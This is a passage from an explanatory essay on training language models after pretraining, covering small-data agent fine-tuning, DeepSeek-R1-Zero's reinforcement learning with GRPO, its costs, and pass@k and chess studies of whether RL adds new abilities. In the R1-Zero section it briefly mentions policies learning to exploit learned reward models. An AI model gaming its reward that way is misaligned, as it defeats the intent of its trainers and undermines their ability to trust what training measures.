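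The gain may be less general than it looks. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and the model worked on them in the same command-line environment where the training sessions were recorded. The paper's example of a user query is a five-stage project to build a Gomoku game, and one of the ten test tasks is also to build one in stages. If that query was in the training set, the test partly measured memory.

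The gains on seven other benchmarks were much smaller. The average of the published scores rose from 42.1% to 45.6% after fine-tuning when the models could use the command-line environment, and from 48.7% to 50.0% when they could not.

GLM-4.5 was also far from a pure predictor. Its developers had built it for reasoning, coding and agent tasks, and about 90% of its tool calls already succeeded. The 78 sessions made an existing agent better at a certain kind of project, which is a much smaller step than turning a base model into an agent.

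### What happened when others trained agents

The closest follow-up, *daVinci-Agency* (2026), used 239 sessions to fine-tune the next version of the same model, GLM-4.6. Each session took the model through a chain of linked changes to a real software project, with an average of 116 tool calls. The average score over six tests rose from 44.1% to 47.5%. Among the agent tests, Toolathlon, which involves many different software tools, had the largest relative gain, from 15.7% to 23.1%. This supports the claim that a few hundred sessions can improve an agent, but the average gain was 3.4 points, compared with LIMI's 28 on AgencyBench.

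Larger datasets made GLM-4.6 worse. Its average fell to 37.3% after training on 66,000 sessions from one public collection, and to 28.1% after training on almost 60,000 from another. Even training on 2,786 sessions from the project's own pipeline, each covering one isolated code change, lowered it to 31.5%. Fine-tuning can evidently damage a working agent if the examples are worse than its existing behavior. The 239 good sessions did little for weaker models. Qwen3-32B's average, for example, rose from 28.0% to 29.2%.

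Models that start out as poor agents seem to need far more demonstrations. In *SWE-Master* (2026), fine-tuning on 60,000 examples raised the share of software problems a model fixed in a test from 6.2% to 57.8%, and the gains only began to level off after about 48,000. *Terminal-World* (2026) also reports that shrinking its set of 5,700 training sessions clearly reduced performance. Removing the failed sessions reduced it even more, possibly because they covered harder tasks and showed how to recover from errors.

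Two other studies also suggest that more examples help agents. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) found that additional examples from a stronger model sometimes hurt performance on text problems but generally helped on agent tasks. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that increasing the training set from 500 to 1,000 coding sessions reduced prediction error about 18 times as much as filtering for quality did, although lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that an agent completes more tasks.

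*Youtu-LLM* (2025) built 200 billion tokens of reasoning and agent sessions for one small model, about 60,000 times as much text as LIMI's 78 recordings. Less might have been enough, but the contrast shows how much LIMI's success with 78 examples depended on starting from GLM-4.5.

### Where the demonstrations come from

The number of examples also leaves out the work that went into producing them.

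| Model | Starting model | Its earlier training | Tokens in the examples | Who produced the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | LLaMA 65B | Pretraining only | 0.75 million | Forum users and the researchers |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Pretraining and instruction tuning | 4.7 million | Gemini |
| LIMI | GLM-4.5 | Pretraining and agent training | 3.3 million | GPT-5 with four PhD students |

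For LIMO, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They collected solutions from human experts, DeepSeek-R1 and other models, and studied them to decide what made a solution worth copying. When they trained on 500 of the problems, using the best grade of solution instead of the worst raised the AIME score by about 15 points.

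A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues tested how much the teacher model contributed by having DeepSeek-R1, instead of Gemini, write the reasoning for the same 1,000 questions. The new model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 26.7% for the original. The training procedure was also the same, so the difference came from the demonstrations.

The student seems to learn mostly a way of working. Only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions in the s1 set were correct, and the R1 version wasn't much better at 63.0%. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) similarly found that training on long reasoning doesn't require flawless examples, and concluded that such training teaches the method of working step by step rather than facts. DeepSeek-R1 had acquired that method through large-scale RL. The 7 GPU-hours for s1 therefore cover copying the result of someone else's reward training,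 but not that training itself. The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured have the same limitation, because they count the finished program but not the effort of finding it.

The follow-up to LIMI didn't use a stronger teacher, since GLM-4.6 produced all 239 sessions itself. But it still relied on outside information, because GLM-4.6 graded each attempt by comparing it with code that human developers had written. The team kept only the attempts that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Training on high-scoring attempts is the simple form of RL from the earlier card game, so this experiment is closer to one round of reward training than its label of supervised fine-tuning suggests.

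Demonstrations are expensive to produce, but once published they can be reused at little cost. Muennighoff and colleagues published their whole dataset, so anyone with a capable model can train on it without building or paying for the teacher model.

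## Reinforcement learning alone on a base model: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Before building DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether a base model could learn to reason from rewards alone, without demonstrations. RL raised the score of this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took about 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

### The training run

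In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They placed each problem in a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks through a user's problem and then answers, with labels around each part. They deliberately left out any advice on how to reason.

The template accounted for part of the change from predictor to question-answerer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models questions without a template. V3-Base was the least likely to answer and often just continued the text. With the template, it answered more often, before any further training.

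The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one or ran its code against tests. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between the required labels. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale RL. The problems covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, but not mathematical proofs, which are difficult to check automatically.

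In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the model made about 5.3 million attempts. (The paper describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 problems, but a later supplement lists only about 80,000 reasoning problems.)

### GRPO and the need for some initial success

DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method until then, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and this network is often as large as the policy. GRPO does without it by comparing attempts at the same problem:

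advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. DeepSeek also used a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but it replaced that model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's change without keeping it close to V3-Base.

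Suppose one of 16 attempts is correct and the reward depends only on accuracy. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If 15 are correct, each of them gets +0.26 and the single failure gets −3.87. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

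The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 2%, as in the earlier Go problem, this is about 28%. If every problem were that hard, about nine of the 32 groups in each step would contain a success. If p were one in a million for every problem, only one group in 62,500 would contain a success. The model would go almost 2,000 steps between successes and have about five in the entire run.

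Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, made the same point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. He argued that RL worked because V3-Base was already a decent guesser. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a version of GRPO that keeps only groups with both correct and incorrect attempts, since the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts are all incorrect or all correct.

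The success of RL also depends heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their responses grew longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek concluded that RL from a base model requires a large enough model, and it did get substantial gains from models with 32 billion parameters or more.

But size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. After RL, it reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

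An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that pretraining data also matters. When they ran RL on a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, its average score on five mathematics tests rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. When they first continued its pretraining on mathematical text, RL raised the average from 6.0% to 14.8%. After further pretraining on questions joined to their answers, RL raised it from 0.14% to 20.7%. Before RL, this last model almost never solved a problem with its most likely response, but RL samples many different responses, and some of them were evidently correct. A very low test score therefore doesn't always mean that RL has no correct responses to reinforce.

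### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's 77.9% on the 2024 AIME is an average over single attempts. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, a larger collection of competition problems, accuracy at the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy at the easier levels reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there.

The responses also grew much longer. On 500 MATH questions, Liu and colleagues found that correct responses averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero. Part of this growth came from DeepSeek's decision to double the maximum response length to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

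Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek highlighted this response as an example of a model discovering a strategy that nobody had taught it.

Liu and colleagues showed that V3-Base already produced a fair number of such reflections before any RL, when given the same template. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested also produced such reflections.

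RL made R1-Zero reflect more often than V3-Base. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. But the responses in Liu and colleagues' sample had become about eight times as long, so these words may not have become more common relative to the length of the text. "Wait" is a partial exception, because the model hardly used it early on and its use spiked after step 8,000, around when DeepSeek raised the length limit.

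It's also unclear how much the reflections help. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. They noted that reflection might still have helped during training by making the model try more approaches.

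d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained smaller Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and examined more than a million responses. The models changed strategy partway through in about 6.3% of them. This share didn't grow with training, and the changes usually went with lower accuracy. Prompting a model to reconsider did help when it was uncertain, by 8.4 points on MATH500. These models improved by only a few points over at most 1,000 steps, so the study says little about what happens in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

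Longer responses may also be partly an artefact of the algorithm. In its original form, GRPO divides each attempt's effect on the model by the attempt's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth as much correction per token as one of 1,000 tokens. When Liu and colleagues removed this bias and a related one while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up. The length bias can't easily explain all of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, though, because it favours shorter answers among correct ones, and R1-Zero's correct answers grew about eightfold too.

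Kambhampati objected more broadly to treating the text as a record of the model's reasoning. When an answer is correct, the reward reinforces every token before it, including dead ends. R1-Zero's rise in accuracy is therefore good evidence that it got better at reaching correct answers, but the "aha moment" is weak evidence of how it reaches them.

### What the run cost

DeepSeek disclosed the cost in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1-Zero trained on 64 × 8 = 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours:

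512 × 198 = 101,376 GPU-hours

At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, training R1-Zero cost about $203,000. Some reports give the number of chips as 648, apparently a misprint of 64 × 8. That would make about 128,000 GPU-hours, which does not match DeepSeek's own total. Pretraining V3-Base took 2.664 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of pretraining |
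|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3-Base | 2,664,000 | $5.3 million | 100% |
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| All three stages after pretraining | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.5% |

News coverage focused on the $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described it as the cost of training R1, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. A Reuters report on CTV News paired the $294,000 with 80 hours of training on 512 chips, which cost only $82,000. Most of the money went to R1-Zero, whose outputs DeepSeek then used to build R1.

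The 3.8% is a share of chip time, and the share of arithmetic operations was probably much smaller. In early 2025, before DeepSeek published these details, Epoch AI estimated that the RL took 6.1 × 10²³ operations, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for pretraining. Epoch assumed 65,536 attempts per step, but the true figure was 512. With the published number of attempts and Epoch's average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of pretraining. Even if the average attempt was three times as long, the share would be below 1%.

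The two shares differ because RL uses chips inefficiently. The model has to write its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle, and some attempts take far longer than others. InstructGPT's 1.6% was a share of operations, so comparing it with R1-Zero's 3.8% would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek's RL used more compute relative to pretraining than InstructGPT's did.

Neither figure includes the work leading up to the run. DeepSeek had first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on a different type of chip and had tried RL on several other models. The $294,000 also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting problems with checkable answers. The V3 figure also excludes earlier research, so the ratio compares only the two successful final runs.

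### What the base model had already read

R1-Zero received no demonstrations after pretraining, but V3-Base's pretraining data included many. DeepSeek acknowledges in the *Nature* supplement that this data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including a significant amount of worked reasoning. It credits this reasoning for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions that RL could then select. Some web pages in the data also contained answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it didn't add intentionally.

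The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B was partly a check on this. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, so its training data couldn't have included o1's reasoning. Its improvement under RL suggests that RL can work on a model that wasn't trained on the output of earlier reasoning models. The model could have learned from ordinary worked solutions, though, and a model trained without any would be a much harder test.

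Some test problems may also have leaked into the pretraining data. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but this can't catch paraphrases. The best evidence that memorisation isn't the main explanation is that R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which was held after its training.

### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

DeepSeek also compared RL with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Both experiments started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with about a twentieth of V3-Base's parameters. One ran RL for more than 10,000 steps, and the other used only SFT, on 800,000 examples from the process that produced R1.

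| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Science questions (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The fine-tuned model did better on all four tests. The two models have the same architecture and starting weights, so a network of this size can reason better than the RL model did. The RL model could probably have carried out strategies that it was unlikely to discover through its own attempts. V3-Base discovered more of them under similar training.

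As with the R1-trained version of s1, the examples depended on the RL that had produced R1, so this isn't a fair comparison of two training methods. Epoch AI suggested that companies such as OpenAI may keep their models' reasoning text secret because reasoning is easy to copy this way.

### What became of RL-only training

R1-Zero was a poor product that mixed English and Chinese within a single response and produced reasoning that was hard to read. It followed formatting instructions on only 46.6% of the prompts in a standard test. In a comparison of general responses, its win rate was 24.7%, while R1's was 87.6%.

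For R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and began with SFT on a few thousand readable solutions. R1-Zero generated these solutions, and people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the correct ones. After this step, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME. A round of RL raised that to 74.0%, and further SFT and RL raised it to 79.8%. The extra stages mostly made the model more usable, and R1-Zero still scored higher on two difficult tests: 88.1% to R1's 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and 75.8% to 71.5% on GPQA.

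Most developers followed R1's recipe of SFT followed by RL, which the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as the dominant approach since then. DeepSeek also used it for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text the single model had written. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses the same three methods and attributes essentially all its gains to better training tasks and environments, and none to new algorithms.

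SFT is most useful when the base model almost never produces the desired behaviour. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tried to train a model to build a small database and look up facts in it. RL directly from the base model failed, even with a reward for the right format, and the model fell back on answering from memory. A short period of SFT before RL fixed this. Models given less SFT started RL with lower scores but ended up about as good as the rest. We would expect this, since the demonstrations only have to make success frequent enough for RL to reinforce it.

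Fine-tuning a model on poor demonstrations before RL can give worse results than RL alone. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos. RL alone raised its score on one test from 67.1% to 71.2%. When the model was first fine-tuned on low-quality reasoning examples, it scored only 64.3% after RL.

RL-only training is still used mainly in research, because it lets researchers see what a base model contributes. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model with openly published training data, includes an RL-only version for this purpose. It reports that the data used late in pretraining can determine whether RL leads to longer, more complex reasoning. It also reports that random rewards didn't improve the model. In that model, at least, the gains depended on rewarding correct answers and didn't come merely from further training on its own text.

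## What repeated sampling reveals before and after training: mathematics and chess

R1-Zero's large gain on AIME was measured on single attempts, so V3-Base might have solved the same problems if it had tried each one a few hundred times. If so, RL made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems, and that should take less training than teaching it a new ability. Several teams have investigated this by sampling models many times on the same problems before and after RL.

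### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues compared published RL-trained models with the models they started from. For mathematics, the starting models were all base models, namely Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion. The problems came from six tests, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. Each base model and its RL-trained counterpart received the same prompt, without worked examples, and had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

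With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every test. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two RL-trained models known for their AIME results, started with a lead of nearly 30%, but their base models still overtook them. The team found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although most of those models had already had other fine-tuning before RL.

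The curves can cross because RL can raise a model's average success rate while making it unable to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and RL raises this rate to 90% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two. Pass@1 then rises from 2% to 72%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 80%. RL had a similar effect on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minerva, increasing both the number of problems it nearly always solved and the number it never solved. In the team's own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

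Yue and colleagues concluded that RL sharpens abilities the base model already has. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model solved. The team also measured the perplexity of the responses, which is how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's responses was about as low as on its own more typical responses, so RL had led the model to write things that the base model was already fairly likely to write.

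The perplexity test is weaker evidence for this argument than the sampling results, which hold across model families and subjects. The test covered two AIME problems, and because perplexity is an average, one improbable but decisive step can have little effect on it when thousands of other tokens are predictable.

The size of the network doesn't cause the limit. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and it stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts.

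The choice of algorithm didn't matter much either. The team trained the same model with six RL methods, and on held-out problems of the same kind, the trained models' pass@1 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, as did making the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's. The base model still solved more problems at large k in both cases, so reduced output variety can explain only part of the result.

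### Were the base model's successes lucky guesses?

Lucky guesses are a particular risk on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A base model can also beat random guessing by ruling out implausible answers or making two mistakes that cancel out.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, its RL-trained version, and used a separate 8-billion-parameter language model to check each piece of reasoning several times. When only the answers had to be correct, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

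The advantage did not appear on every test. On two easier tests, the base model found correct solutions within a few tries, so RL had little to improve. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement under the stricter measure either. The team thought this was because DAPO had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding correct answers can favour correct reasoning, even though nothing checks the reasoning. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. If 10% of a model's attempts are sound, and 90% of these reach the right answer compared with 10% of the rest, then under GRPO the sound attempts receive an average advantage of +1.87 and the unsound ones −0.21. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common. These are averages, however, and an unsound attempt that happens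 to reach the right answer still receives the full reward. When the team repeated DAPO's training, many correct answers to the easier training questions still came from flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

Guessing probably inflates the base models' results on AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern. For each model, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that it had solved, but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they found valid solutions from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, and from the RL-trained model for four of six. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports, based on a random sample that its authors read, that most correct answers came from valid reasoning, especially at large k. The curves also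 crossed in programming, where lucky guesses are much rarer.

These samples are small, and the 8-billion-parameter judge makes mistakes, so neither side has settled how many of the AIME successes were genuine. Even if Wen and colleagues are right, the trained model's lead over up to 1,024 attempts shows only that the base model finds sound solutions less often. On problems where the base model found none, its chance of success per attempt might still be one in several thousand.

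### What prolonged training gains and loses

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually take a model beyond its base. Researchers at Nvidia investigated this with ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it was a trained reasoner rather than a pure predictor. They modified GRPO to keep the model's attempts varied and, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero, periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty. They concluded that RL had expanded what the model could solve. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites ProRL as evidence that reasoning can keep improving over thousands of training steps.

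Four of those developers later took part in a larger test of that conclusion. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled ProRL models and their starting model thousands of times per question, and up to 16,384 times on some puzzles. They then compared the results question by question. For the second version of ProRL, the counts were:

| | ProRL solved it | ProRL didn't solve it |
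|---|---|---|
| **Starting model solved it** | 2,388 | 175 |
| **Starting model didn't solve it** | 48 | 793 |

ProRL solved some problems that its starting model could not, but it lost the ability to solve more than three times as many. Wu and colleagues call this an invisible leash. They found a net loss in all eight RL-trained models they compared with their starting points, although the loss was small in the 14-billion-parameter models.

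The totals somewhat overstate how much the starting model's abilities limit the trained model. The model trained with ProRL lost about 7% of the questions that the starting model could solve and gained about 6% of those it couldn't. Losses outnumber gains mainly because the starting model could already solve three quarters of the questions, so there were far more to lose than to gain. Some questions will also have moved between solved and unsolved by chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may not solve it in a given sample.

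The effects of RL varied by puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the share solved in one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both it and the starting model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested, so these are the most likely cases of RL adding an ability.

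According to *BroRL* (2025), the second version of ProRL plateaued after 3,000 steps, and about 134 more hours of the same training left it worse. It improved again when the researchers increased the number of attempts per problem, which gives rare solutions more chances to appear and earn a reward.

### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

RL can't reinforce a solution the model never produces, but supervised fine-tuning can supply one. Wu and colleagues found signs of this when they trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same dataset with each method. Supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts on all six tests, while RL reduced it on four. On Minerva, the RL version scored higher than the fine-tuned version with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%).

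Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined the two methods. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, and only some of these were base models. In each of three rounds, they first gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find which ones it could barely solve and which it couldn't solve at all. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near that boundary, and the team fine-tuned the weaker model on these solutions. Finally, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems suited to the model's current level.

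Averaged over the five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models had failed on 538 problems, counting a problem once for each model that failed on it. Afterwards, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 they had previously solved, so total failures fell to 350.

The result shows that training can move a model's boundary with few teacher solutions, since no model needed more than 103 over the three rounds. It doesn't show that RL alone can do so, because the solutions brought in information from a stronger model, much as the demonstrations for s1 and LIMI did. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the solutions from that of the carefully chosen training problems.

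The starting scores may also be unreliable. One of the five models, a small DeepSeek reasoner, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Yet Wen and colleagues had chosen this model to judge other models' AIME solutions. Its scores here are so low that the test conditions may have kept it from using its ability, for example by cutting off long responses. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to work within those conditions.

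### Thirty-six training runs in chess

Researchers can rarely tell how much of a large language model's ability at a task came from pretraining, because they can't afford to repeat pretraining with different amounts of data. Chess models are small enough to pretrain repeatedly. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) put chess models through the same training stages as a language model.

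They first pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. At this stage the models were pure predictors, like AlphaGo's first network. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with written-out reasoning. This reasoning listed several possible continuations of the game, without any words, and then the one to play. A pretrained model had proposed the continuations, and a chess program had picked the best one. In the final stage, RL, a model earned a reward of 1 if it played every move of a puzzle's solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

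For the main comparison, the team took models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), stopped their pretraining at different points, and ran RL on each. This produced 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, a simple formula described the results:

score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / 10²⁰)

Here, the score is pass@1, the pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts human moves, and RL compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in RL. The function f gives the expected score after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The number g is how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the score. It depends mostly on how many tokens the model was pretrained on, and less on the model's size. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by a little under two percentage points.

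Better predictors therefore scored higher after the same amount of RL and usually improved faster as RL continued. The absolute rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL was 0.93 at small amounts of RL compute and 0.99 at large ones. Pretraining loss was a poorer guide to the score before RL. A model's score before RL can understate how much it has learned from prediction, as with the Llama model that solved almost nothing until RL began.

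Shen and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others, with a typical error of about two points. The error rose to nearly five points when they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, so the formula is less reliable for models larger than those it was fitted to. It also can't hold indefinitely, because scores level off. But the team found the same pattern in a language model with about a billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics and stopped at 14 stages between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

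The runs also show how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, starting RL early meant starting from a weak predictor, and the additional RL didn't make up for it. At large budgets, further pretraining brought smaller gains, and RL became the better use of the compute. The fitted formula gives a similar trend across model sizes, from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. These exact shares may not carry over to language models, which have far larger vocabularies and depend on knowledge of the world.

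The case for more RL depends on measuring single attempts. When each model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL improved the smallest of the four models but left the larger ones' scores almost unchanged and sometimes slightly lower. More pretraining often raised their scores more than RL did. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

### What happened to individual moves

In chess, researchers can also measure how RL changes the probability of each choice, because a position has a limited number of legal moves and each puzzle has a known best move. Shen and colleagues did this for a 50-million-parameter model by estimating the probability of every legal move before and after RL, averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning.

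RL sharpened the model's preferences among moves on average, but it also reordered them. If it had only sharpened them, raising every probability to the same power and rescaling would reproduce its effect. A power of 2, for example, would change probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%. After 750 steps of RL, the best-fitting power was 1.35, but applying it removed only 17% of the difference between the model's choices before and after RL. Fitting a separate power to each position removed about half of the difference in a typical position.

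On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. It also more often did harm there, by strengthening the model's most probable wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

Both effects appeared in one of the hardest puzzles. The pretrained predictor gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the right one was still improbable. During RL, the right move became the most probable, while a different wrong move kept a substantial share.

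This mixture helps explain the results for 16 attempts. Making a rare correct move more likely makes a puzzle solvable, while making a wrong move more likely reduces the chance of success even with many attempts. These effects can cancel out over a whole set of puzzles. In their reasoning, the models learned to consider more and better alternatives, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

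The finding that RL "surfaced" nearly absent moves is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds. The team counted a move as nearly absent if its probability was below 5% after fine-tuning, which had already changed the predictor. A move with a probability of 4% appears in at least one of eight attempts 28% of the time, so RL would often have an example to reinforce. However, most puzzles need several correct moves in a row. If three moves each have a probability of 4%, the whole solution appears about once in 16,000 attempts, and getting the model to find it within a few attempts is a much larger change.

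### How rare can an ability be and still count as "already present"?

Language models give every permitted token a nonzero probability, so every finite text has some chance of appearing, as Wu and colleagues point out, including a correct proof of any theorem. If any chance of producing a solution counted as being able to solve the problem, RL could never add anything new. Yue and colleagues agree that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Their claim is about solutions that appear within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which are practical numbers to sample.

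A claim that a model had or lacked an ability therefore needs to include a success rate, and experiments can only put limits on that rate. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After 8,192 failures, the limit is 0.04%. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, the original models may have solved some of the 226 problems that Cai and colleagues' models learned to solve.

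The rate matters more than the label in determining how much training is needed. The table shows what different rates imply for a model trained on a single problem, with 16 attempts per group, as in R1-Zero's training.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts until the first success | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 56% | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | 50 | 28% | 99% |
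| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.5% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.03% |

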